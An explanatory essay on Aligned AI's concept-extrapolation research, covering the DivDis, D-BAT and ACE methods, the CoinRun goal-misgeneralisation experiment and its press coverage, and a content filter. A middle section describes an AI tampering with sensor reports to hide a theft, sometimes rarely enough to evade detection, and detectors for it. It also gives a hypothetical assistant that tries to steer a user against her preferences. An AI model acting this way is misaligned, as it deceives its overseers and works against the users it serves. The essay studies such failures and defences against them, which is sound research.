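Suppose that half the faces smile, half the words are "HAPPY", and the two conflict at a rate r, equally often in each direction. The mutual information between face and word, in bits, is then

I = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

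If r is 10%, the mutual information is 1 − 0.332 − 0.137, or about 0.53 bits. Someone who knows the word can guess the expression correctly nine times out of ten. The mutual information is zero when r is 50% and one bit when r is 100%, because the expression is then always the opposite of the word.

DivDis trains its two heads to push the mutual information between their predictions towards zero. At a mix rate of 10%, a perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier have 0.53 bits of mutual information, so DivDis penalises the pair it is supposed to find. It can lower the penalty by making the heads disagree on images where face and word match, but then one of them has to be wrong.

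In a set of 1,000 unlabelled images, 100 of which are real conflicts, two independent heads that each answer "happy" half the time must disagree on 500. Even if those 500 include all 100 conflicts, the other 400 disagreements each produce a mistake. D-BAT aims for disagreement on all 1,000 images, which would produce 900 mistakes.

| Aim | Disagreements among 1,000 images | Mistakes if 100 images conflict | Mistakes if 500 conflict | Mistakes if all 1,000 conflict |
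|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (DivDis) | 500 | at least 400 | possibly none | at least 500 |
| Full disagreement (D-BAT) | 1,000 | at least 900 | at least 500 | possibly none |

These are the mistakes each method would make if it fully achieved its aim. In practice the heads must also fit the labelled images, which look much like the unlabelled ones without conflicts, and this makes the aim harder to achieve. Lowering the weight on disagreement reduces the mistakes, but also makes the heads less likely to learn another feature.

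The best mix rate for DivDis is 50% if and only if at least one of the two features is evenly balanced. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a collapsed lung and one in ten shows a chest drain. If the two were independent, they would conflict in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the X-rays. Because drains treat collapsed lungs, the real figure would be lower, and DivDis's target would still be too high.

### Tests by other researchers

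*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on circumstances. The researchers, who had developed neither method, always scored the best classifier a method produced. This assumes a perfect choice, so the results measure only whether the right classifier was among those produced.

The researchers began with points in a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the unintended one separates top from bottom. Labelled points appear only in the top left and bottom right corners, where the rules agree. They fixed one classifier to the top–bottom rule and let the other be any straight line through the centre.

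When every unlabelled point was a conflict, D-BAT found the left–right rule, but DivDis learned a diagonal line halfway between the two rules, because independence required it to disagree on only half the points. When half the points were conflicts, DivDis found the left–right rule, but D-BAT inverted the top–bottom rule. This maximised disagreement but misclassified the labelled points.

The same pattern appeared in images of digits joined to cars or trucks, where accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Adjusting the weight on disagreement did not make up for this. As the mix rate fell from 50% to zero, both methods became steadily worse at separating the features.

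The differences were smaller on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the unintended one. DivDis, modified to train its classifiers in sequence, scored 84.8% at a mix rate of 100% and 86.1% at 50%, while D-BAT scored 84.6% and 82.8%. Without any conflicts, their scores fell to 73.2% and 74.6% respectively. A moderate mismatch may therefore do little harm on a realistic dataset, but a lack of conflicts still lowers accuracy substantially.

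The choice of network mattered as much as the data. On the waterbird pictures and a set of household and office objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, was a poor predictor of which would work.

Earlier training on other pictures made an even larger difference. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis scored 28.9% with a network trained from scratch and 81.3% with one already trained on ImageNet. D-BAT's score rose from 25.3% to 59.1%. Much of the knowledge of which features are natural seems to come from this earlier training, with the disagreement penalty mainly helping the network use it.

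The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. One experiment with D-BAT used the same labelled pictures with two different unlabelled sets. With one set, a simple network scored 89.2% and ResNet18, a more elaborate network, scored 56.7%. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. The two networks tended to learn different shortcuts, and D-BAT worked when its network's shortcut consistently failed on the unlabelled pictures.

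Training more classifiers did not help, even though a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. With one of the weaker networks on the waterbird pictures, D-BAT scored 57.1% with either two or five classifiers. DivDis fell from 49.4% with two to 48.4% with five, and did worse still with 64. Longer lists also require more computation for methods that train a new network for each hypothesis. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) describe this way of training a diverse set of models as computationally demanding.

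A theorem in *Unraveling the Key Components* shows that a network could produce many very different sets of answers and still have learned nothing useful. For some numbers of unlabelled images n, there are 2n − 1 sets of answers, any two of which differ on at least half of the images, yet none is right on more than half. With four images, there are seven such sets.

Armstrong's proposal needs the right extension of a concept to appear on the AI's list. Diversification can put it there only if the network already tends to learn the features that people care about. His claim that "make people happy" would be easy to find with a good model of the world relies on a similar assumption.

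### ACE: disagreement only where it is most likely

In 2023 Aligned AI reported that ACE could overcome a strong simplicity bias. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. A coloured bar is far simpler than an expression, so an ordinary classifier would probably learn only the colour. The company said that ACE separated expression from colour.

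It gave no accuracy figures for this demonstration. One reader found the demonstration impressive but wondered how it could work without much earlier training or specialist knowledge, and how anyone could know that the algorithm was choosing between expression and colour. The question about earlier training was a good one, given the results for DivDis and D-BAT. If the network had already learned from other photographs, it may have had a concept of a smile before it was shown the bars.

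Outsiders could not check this because the company had not published the algorithm. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used the algorithm to train an agent for a video game, but said only that it was proprietary and combined unlabelled data with diversification. Daniels and colleagues, whose work Aligned AI partly funded, published a full description two years later.

Like DivDis, ACE trains heads on a shared network. Its user must supply a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%. ACE then works through the data in small batches, and in each one it does the following:

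1. It trains both heads, A and B, to give the right answers on the labelled images.
2. For every unlabelled image, it calculates the probability that A answers "happy" and B answers "sad", and the probability of the reverse.
3. It selects the images with the highest probability of each kind of conflict, taking only as many as the lower bound requires.
4. It trains the heads to give those conflicting answers with more confidence, and ignores the other unlabelled images.

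Suppose head A gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 on some image, while head B gives it 0.4. The probability that A answers "happy" and B answers "sad" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. On another image they give "happy" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, so the same probability is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. ACE would select the first image, where this probability is higher, and train A towards "happy" and B towards "sad". For each selected image the loss is −log p_A(happy) − log p_B(sad), which is zero when A is certain of "happy" and B is certain of "sad".

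At the start, the heads differ only slightly and more or less by chance. ACE enlarges these differences where they are greatest, in the hope that the heads will learn different features. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts correspond to natural clusters in the data, with few images in between. Making the heads confident moves the boundaries between their answers into those gaps, whereas DivDis does nothing to prevent a boundary from cutting through a cluster.

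Of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, ACE with a lower bound of 10% selects 100, the exact number of real conflicts, so a perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier get no penalty. Daniels and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the bound for each kind of conflict is no higher than its true rate. With DivDis, such a pair gets the lowest possible penalty only at the mix rate that makes the features independent, and with D-BAT only at a mix rate of 100%.

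The theorem doesn't guarantee that ACE will find the true pair, because other pairs may also incur no penalty. Ordinary training wouldn't penalise the true pair either, since it ignores the unlabelled images and so penalises no answers on them. The proof shows that ACE's penalty won't push the algorithm away from the true pair once it has found it.

If the bound is too high, this protection disappears. With a bound of 50% and a true mix rate of 10%, ACE would select 500 images, of which only 100 are real conflicts, and train the heads to make 400 mistakes, as many as in the DivDis example. Daniels and colleagues reduce the damage by starting the bound at zero and raising it gradually during training.

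### How well ACE worked

Daniels and colleagues tested two versions of ACE, with bounds of 10% and 50%, on six datasets with a complete spurious correlation. One was an artificial set of points, two joined digits to pictures of clothes or vehicles, and the other three used pictures of birds, pictures of celebrities and pairs of sentences. The researchers varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. The datasets did not include HappyFaces, so the results can't be compared with the company's 2022 scores.

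At a mix rate of 10%, the version of ACE with the 10% bound did best on average. At 50% and above, the version with the 50% bound did best, even at the mix rates that suit DivDis and D-BAT. The version with the 10% bound got worse as conflicts became more common, although its bound was still correct. A bound that is far too low is safe according to the theorem, but in practice it makes the algorithm learn from too few of the conflicts.

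The team also tried the original waterbird pictures, in which some labelled birds do appear against the wrong background. It scored one head on identifying the bird and the other on identifying the background, using the correct test answers to decide which head was which.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
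| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE was hardly better than DivDis at identifying birds, and the difference on the worst combination was well within the variation between runs. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as well. That matters for Armstrong's purposes, because an algorithm that asks a human which concept they meant needs to have learned each one well.

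D-BAT's result looks suspiciously poor. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for it on a version of the same dataset, with the penalty weight α set to 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15, about 1,500 times as large, though the two programs may not scale the penalty in the same way. They chose the settings for all three methods by total loss on held-out data, which requires no labels for the new situation, and they acknowledge that this criterion suits ACE better than its rivals. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled pictures to choose their settings.

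So the comparison probably understates what a well-tuned D-BAT can do. It does show a practical advantage of ACE. A user with no labels for the new situation has no reliable way to tune D-BAT, whereas Daniels and colleagues found that ACE's held-out loss tracked accuracy almost perfectly.

The lower bound still has to be chosen, and it matters more than any other setting. Someone who knows the field may be able to estimate it. A radiologist, for example, might know roughly how many patients with a collapsed lung haven't yet received a drain. Otherwise, Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many different bounds. The held-out loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise noticeably. This worked very well on the artificial pictures and moderately well on the realistic ones. But the researchers used the correct answers to set the threshold for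 how large a rise counts, and they call that threshold ad hoc.

They name one other fundamental limit, which is that the heads may disagree because of something irrelevant. If the heads happen to differ most on blurred photographs, ACE will train them to differ even more on those. As long as both heads still fit the labels, nothing in the method corrects this.

Scale is another limitation. All the experiments used two heads. The formula allows more, but n heads can disagree in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is six for three heads and 1,022 for ten.

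Rare conflicts are also difficult for ACE. Each batch contained 64 unlabelled images, so a mix rate of 10% gives about six conflicts per batch. At 1%, more than half of the batches would contain none, and ACE would need larger batches or another way to select images. No experiment used a mix rate below 10%, so ACE remains far from Aligned AI's hope of detecting an ambiguity from a single image.

### Catching false reports from a language model

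Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, a problem close to Armstrong's example of an AI that interferes with carbon dioxide sensors. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reports are always accurate in a trusted set of examples, but in an untrusted set, an AI may have let a thief take the diamond and altered the reports. A detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond is safe from cases where the reports are false, even though "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" fit the trusted examples equally well.

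The researchers assume that the AI never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can conflict only when the reports are good and the outcome is bad. They therefore trained the heads to disagree only in that way. The head that answers "no" in a conflict must be the one that tracks the diamond, so nobody has to specify which concept they meant.

The experiments used two small language models, with 350 million and one billion parameters, and two sets of examples, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. An existing method did best, with 0.985 on the diamond examples and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond examples, did less well on the stories, and beat DivDis on both.

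The winning method learns from cases in which the sensors contradict one another, as when an AI has altered some but not others. ACE did not use these contradictions. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be useful against an AI clever enough to alter every sensor consistently, since the winning method would then have nothing to learn from.

The researchers used the version of ACE with a 10% bound, which gave it an advantage because about 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted data were fakes. People overseeing a real AI would not know how often it tampered, and a careful AI might do so in one case out of thousands. ACE also needs some successful tampering in its unlabelled data to learn what tampering looks like. That may be acceptable when the loss is a diamond, but ACE is little help if the first successful deception could be catastrophic.

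## CoinRun, 2023: the claim to have solved goal misgeneralisation in a video game

The classifiers in the HappyFaces tests only labelled pictures. In 2023 Aligned AI tried ACE on an agent, which acts on what it has learned, in the video game CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues subtitled their paper on the result "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

### How the game became a test of goals

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to run and jump past lava and monsters to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to measure overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones. A program generates the levels, so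 researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played.

One network solved 99% of its 100 training levels, but only 67% of new ones. After training on an unlimited supply of levels, it solved 98% of new ones. But the coin was at the far right in every level, including the new ones.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the end wall, and then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

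This behaviour fits at least two goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the same training had produced different wrong goals in the agent's two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

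### What counts as misgeneralising

Armstrong and colleagues define the problem using two reward functions. The intended one, R, gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin. The proxy, R′, gives 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. Let E be the training levels and E′ the new ones, let π be the agent's policy, and let π^R be a policy that earns as much of R as possible. The agent misgeneralises if, for some R′,

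on E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

on E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R.

An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right behave the same on the training levels but differently on the new ones. On the new levels, this agent behaves like the one whose goal is to go right.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. If an agent plays well in training but freezes in every new level, someone could write a reward function that favours good play on the old levels and freezing on the new ones, and the agent would count as pursuing it. Armstrong had met this difficulty in his work with Mindermann, where anything a person did could be interpreted as exactly what they wanted.

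Langosco and colleagues have a stricter definition that deals with this. They compare the probability that a goal-seeking agent would produce a run τ, p_agt(τ), with the probability that a mechanical rule for turning observations into moves would produce it, p_dev(τ). Misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They tried this in a small grid where each square was a possible goal. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that runs heading for the goal's old position were goal-seeking, and 0.07 for runs that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun researchers mostly have to judge by watching what the agent does.

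*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. An agent that couldn't learn to get a coin in the middle of a level, however it was trained, would have a problem with its abilities and not just its goal.

### Moving the coin during training

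A simple way to prevent the failure in CoinRun is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of these levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and that doing so in more levels improved it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs. When they spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

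They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as with a visible one, so it had probably been getting its coins by bumping into them on the way to the end.

To use this remedy, designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues note that many things stay fixed in any training environment, such as the absence of a pandemic or a world war, and nobody can anticipate all the ones that will matter. The varied levels also need correct rewards, which a game can supply automatically but a hospital or a road can't.

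Shah and colleagues suggested another approach, in which a system keeps every hypothesis that fits its training and consults a human when the hypotheses disagree. They warned that a system may be too cautious to be useful if it waits for all its hypotheses to agree, and that if it averages them, the result depends heavily on the weight each hypothesis starts with. Aligned AI's experiment applied this general idea with two hypotheses.

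### Fifty levels and two pictures

Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. The ACE agent learned from levels of the same kind, and then went through these steps:

1. It explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward.
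2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. Each example contained the last two frames, since a single frame doesn't show how fast the character is moving, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.
3. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ corresponded to going right and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. A human could look at two images, one that scored highly on each candidate, and pick the one that showed success.
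5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also made a "prudent" agent, which skipped the fourth step and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. For comparison, they wrote a simple script that chose at random whether to move right, jump right or move down and to the right. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

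| Agent | Human choice of goal | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that moves right | none | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | none | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | none | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | one choice between two images | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The script's high score shows how often a coin lies in the path of anything that moves right. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the standard agent's small advantage to its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

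They also describe two levels in which the agents behaved differently. In one, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jumped over the coin. The standard agent then jumped against the end wall for the rest of the level, but the ACE agent turned back and got the coin. In the other, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent went straight for the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach the agent.

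The first level is the better evidence of a changed goal, because a more skilful right-moving agent might get more coins by surviving longer but would have no reason to turn back. But Armstrong and colleagues chose these levels as illustrations and give no figure for how often the ACE agent turned back. The invisible-coin test would have been a good check. If the ACE agent's score fell to the standard agent's level when it couldn't see the coin, its whole advantage would have to come from seeking coins.

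### Where "four-fold" comes from

Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE agent's result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". The ACE agent did not get four times as many coins. It got 71.70 ÷ 59.13 = 1.21 times as many, or 21% more. The larger figure compares how far each agent beat the script:

(71.70 − 55.50) ÷ (59.13 − 55.50) = 16.20 ÷ 3.63 ≈ 4.5

Subtracting a baseline makes sense, because coins that an agent hits by accident are not evidence of its goal. But the divisor is so small that the ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The ratio would have been 5.8 if the script had scored one percentage point higher, and 3.7 if it had scored one point lower.

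The script is also not quite the right baseline, because it can't avoid monsters and so dies in levels that a skilled agent would survive. A better baseline would be an agent that had the standard agent's skills but ignored coins. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about the standard agent, it already fits that description, and its score should be the baseline. Its lead over the baseline would then be zero, so no ratio could be calculated.

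The plain difference of 12.57 percentage points doesn't have this problem, and it is too large to be an accident of which levels came up in the test. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of each score is about √(0.717 × 0.283 ÷ 50,000), or 0.2 percentage points, so the difference is around 40 times its own standard error. The ACE agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained was clearly better at getting coins than the standard agent they trained.

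Another ACE agent trained the same way might not do as well, because training involves chance. Testing one agent on more levels doesn't measure this variation. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their experiments three to five times, and Shah and colleagues used ten runs. Armstrong and colleagues give one score for each kind of agent and no measure of the variation between runs.

### How much the human's answer was worth

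Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment". This is true of the prudent agent. The best-scoring agent received no rewards from the game, but it was told which of two possible rewards was correct, which is one bit of information.

The prudent agent beat the standard agent by 6.29 points, and the human's choice added another 6.28. So half of the improvement came from ACE without any human help. This supports Armstrong's idea that an AI can act reasonably well under several extensions of its goal while it waits for an answer.

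Prudence was fairly easy in this game, because an agent can often reach both the coin and the far end. But if getting the coin ended the level, as in the original game, an agent that wanted both rewards had to reach the end first and then come back, with more chances to die on the way. This may be one reason the prudent agent got fewer coins. A plain average also gives an agent half the full reward for reaching the end and ignoring the coin. The sum of logarithms that Armstrong had proposed earlier would have given the agent a stronger incentive to achieve both goals.

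The single bit was so valuable because the researchers and ACE had already done most of the work. The researchers knew that the coin's position was the important change, and they supplied 50 levels in which it varied. They had the agent explore by moving right, which takes it past coins and towards end walls. ACE then found two candidate goals, one of which was correct. If neither had been, the choice between them would have been useless. The permeable wall had already shown that "go right" and "go to the wall" are different goals, so even CoinRun has more than two possible goals.

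Still, ACE could greatly reduce the work of correcting a goal outside games when a person has to judge every success. Placing coins at random in 2% of 100,000 training levels means providing a correct reward in 2,000 levels. ACE used 50 levels without rewards and one answer.

The last step also partly answers a criticism of value extrapolation, that finding the right goal doesn't make a network pursue it. The chosen candidate served as a reward function, and ordinary training with it changed the agent's behaviour. But the agent could practise on levels where the two goals conflicted, and its mistakes did no harm.

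### Solved?

The ACE agent failed to get the coin in 28.30% of the levels, or 14,150 out of 50,000. The standard agent failed in 40.87%, so ACE eliminated a little under a third of the failures.

Some of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with goals. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that passed the coin and reached the end. Armstrong and colleagues counted only whether the agent got the coin, so their 28% failure rate includes both agents that died on the way to it and agents that went past it. They note that their scores can't be compared directly with the earlier scores, though one of the earlier researchers told them their method was reasonable.

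The experiment did not include an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, which would have shown how much room for improvement there was. Cobbe and colleagues reached 98%, but with the coin always at the end of the level, and some randomly placed coins may be harder to reach. The ACE agent would have closed 38% of the gap between the script's score and the best possible score if the best possible score were also 98%, or 66% if it were 80%.

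The agent may also have needed more practice. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 time steps to finish a level, so 100,000 steps is enough for about 200 to 2,000 levels. The original training was 2,000 times as long. Alternatively, R₁ may have been poor at detecting coins. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how accurate R₁ was or what happened with longer training, so the cause of the remaining failures is unknown.

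Aligned AI tested ACE on only one game, although Langosco and colleagues had published others. In one, a mouse learns to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the cheese is then placed elsewhere. In another, an agent earns rewards by opening chests, which requires keys. It trains where keys are scarce, and when they become plentiful it collects far more than it can use. The chest game would have been a harder test for ACE, because keys are useful up to a point, and the intended goal and the proxy are not two objects that a person could tell apart in a pair of pictures.

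In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues call success in one test environment "a good start" and say that ACE "could scale to a full solution". This describes the experiment more accurately than their title does. They showed that an agent can recover the intended goal from unrewarded experience and one human answer, and that doing so makes it noticeably better at the task.

One reader of the company's announcement doubted that the problem would arise in really dangerous systems. The reader argued that an AI able to do scientific research would notice, on seeing a misplaced coin, that two hypotheses fitted its past rewards, and would try an experiment or ask someone. An AI unable to do this would be too limited to improve itself and therefore much less dangerous. The argument assumes that an AI that can work out what people meant will also try to do it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling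 assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. During the pandemic, it has learned that she would prefer a video call, but it still tries to talk her into going to a restaurant because its goal has not changed.

### The press and the Uber crash

In its press release, Aligned AI said that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark and that ACE worked out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would". The release gave no scores and didn't mention the human's choice between two images. The benchmark has no pass mark, so it's unclear what surpassing it would mean.

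Kahn gave the scores in *Fortune*, rounded to 59% and 72%, and said that the breakthrough still had to hold up in real-world testing. But he called the standard agent "the previous best AI software", though it was an ordinary agent the company had trained for comparison. He also described the script as performing random actions, though it always moved right. A player that pressed every button at random would probably have got fewer coins.

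Kahn wrote that ACE tests its two hypotheses against the new data until it finds one that fits. In the published experiment, both hypotheses fitted and a human had to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, but they leave this to later papers. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 levels, and that the company was aiming for an agent that would find the right goal the first time it met something unfamiliar.

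Kahn said this ability would have been needed to save the woman an Uber self-driving car killed in Arizona in 2018. In his account, Uber trained the software only on pictures of pedestrians in crosswalks, so it learned to recognise crosswalks instead of people. Armstrong and colleagues also cite the crash as an example of goal misgeneralisation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes a more complicated failure. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was walking a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its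 record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. It also wasn't allowed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

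The missing crosswalk did matter. The investigators found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which Fortune (2019) had reported four years before Kahn's article. But they describe an omission by the designers and bad rules for tracking and braking, not software that had learned to look for crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history and to brake even when it couldn't avoid a collision, and neither change requires a better concept of a pedestrian.

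The 2023 version of ACE could not have helped that night either, because it would have needed earlier recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, time to retrain and possibly an answer from a human. An engineer with such recordings could have labelled the people in them instead.

### Later work on the same problem

No outside team seems to have repeated the ACE experiment, and the 2025 paper that described the algorithm includes no tests of it on games. Other researchers have continued to work on goal misgeneralisation, mostly with different methods.

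In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun to study when an agent should ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an "expert" with the coin in random places. When the first agent was unsure what to do, as measured by the probabilities it gave to its possible moves, it asked for help and the expert chose its next move.

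Help improved the agent's score, but the agent usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, and most often asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked at random times did significantly better. Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations, which raised the score only to about the level of random asking.

To find out how much room for improvement was left, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than asking for help at random. The first, which received the game's images, called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The second, which received only the agent's internal representation of the images, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without,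 and seemed to be responding to ledges instead. The researchers therefore suspected that the agent had no internal representation of the coin.

These results help to explain why ACE suited CoinRun. ACE worked from the game's images, so it could find the coin even if the trained agent had stopped representing it. The results also point to a step that Armstrong and colleagues skipped. Armstrong's procedure begins when an AI notices that a concept has splintered, but in the 2023 experiment the researchers decided when the agent should start looking for new hypotheses. Trinh and colleagues found that an ordinary agent is bad at recognising when to start.

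A language model can take over part of the human's role. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the mouse's behaviour in the cheese mazes and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of their queries, its answers identified that the training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, used the model to choose between pairs of runs, and turned about 1,800 of these comparisons into a reward function.

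The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. It generalised better in seven of the set-ups, which differed in how far the cheese moved during training, and equally well in three. It did not improve when the cheese always stayed in the same spot, which is the case of complete spurious correlation that ACE is meant to handle. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner in those mazes finds the cheese every time, so even a perfect reward function has nothing to correct. The ACE agent, by contrast, did its extra training on levels where the coin had moved.

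Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the training objective instead. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and its own:

regret(π, level) = best possible score − score of π

Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training does little to change its behaviour, but its regret in the remaining mazes is 1. In minimax-regret training, an adversary finds mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains it on those, so the rare mazes become common in training.

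Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that reveal the error are rare enough. They also proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret must do nearly as well as possible on the new levels. In their experiments with the cheese in a corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese elsewhere, while the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced method, which was given the best possible score for every level, succeeded at every nonzero rate they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

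This is stronger evidence than a single score on a single game, since it combines a theorem with repeated runs in three environments. But the method assumes a reliable reward in the unusual levels where the designers' intentions are hardest to specify. It also needs such levels to appear in training, or a way to create them. Aligned AI's agent could practise on the unusual levels but received no rewards from the game there. ACE is therefore useful to a designer who has seen unusual cases but can't score them, while a designer who can score them should train on them.

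A third possibility is to predict the wrong goal in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, training some to seek first one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, and their preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour.

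Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns evidently depends on the details of the shapes, colours and training. Brown and Young's model predicts these choices from an agent's training history, but its designers first have to specify which features might matter, and in their mazes they had chosen the features themselves.

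## The move to checking chatbot conversations, and where the company stands

ChatGPT came out nine months after Armstrong announced Aligned AI. By 2023 many businesses wanted their own chatbots but worried about what the chatbots might write to customers. The founders had hoped to sell solutions to everyday problems like this one. Aligned AI began making tools for language models while it was still working on CoinRun.

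### The content filter

One of these tools was a filter for toxic or inappropriate text. In May 2023, Kahn reported in *Some small startups making headway on generative A.I.’s biggest challenges* that it had done much better than OpenAI's filter in two tests.

| Test | OpenAI's filter | Aligned AI's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge created by Jigsaw, a division of Google | about 32% | 97% |
| Evaluation data from OpenAI | 79% | 93% |

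The OpenAI data probably came from the set described in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). OpenAI released that set with a moderation tool that was free for developers using its models, so Aligned AI was trying to sell an alternative to something many of its customers already had.

Kahn describes the Jigsaw score as the share of problematic chatbot responses that each system filtered out. A filter that blocked every response would score 100%, so a buyer would also need to know how many harmless responses each system blocked, which Kahn doesn't report. For example, if a chatbot writes 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are toxic, a filter that catches 97% of the toxic ones misses 30. If it also blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 4,950 of them, and only about one in six blocked responses is toxic.

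Gorman told Kahn that a business might have hundreds of thousands of conversations, and that missing 3% of the toxic ones would still lead to a lot of bad outcomes.

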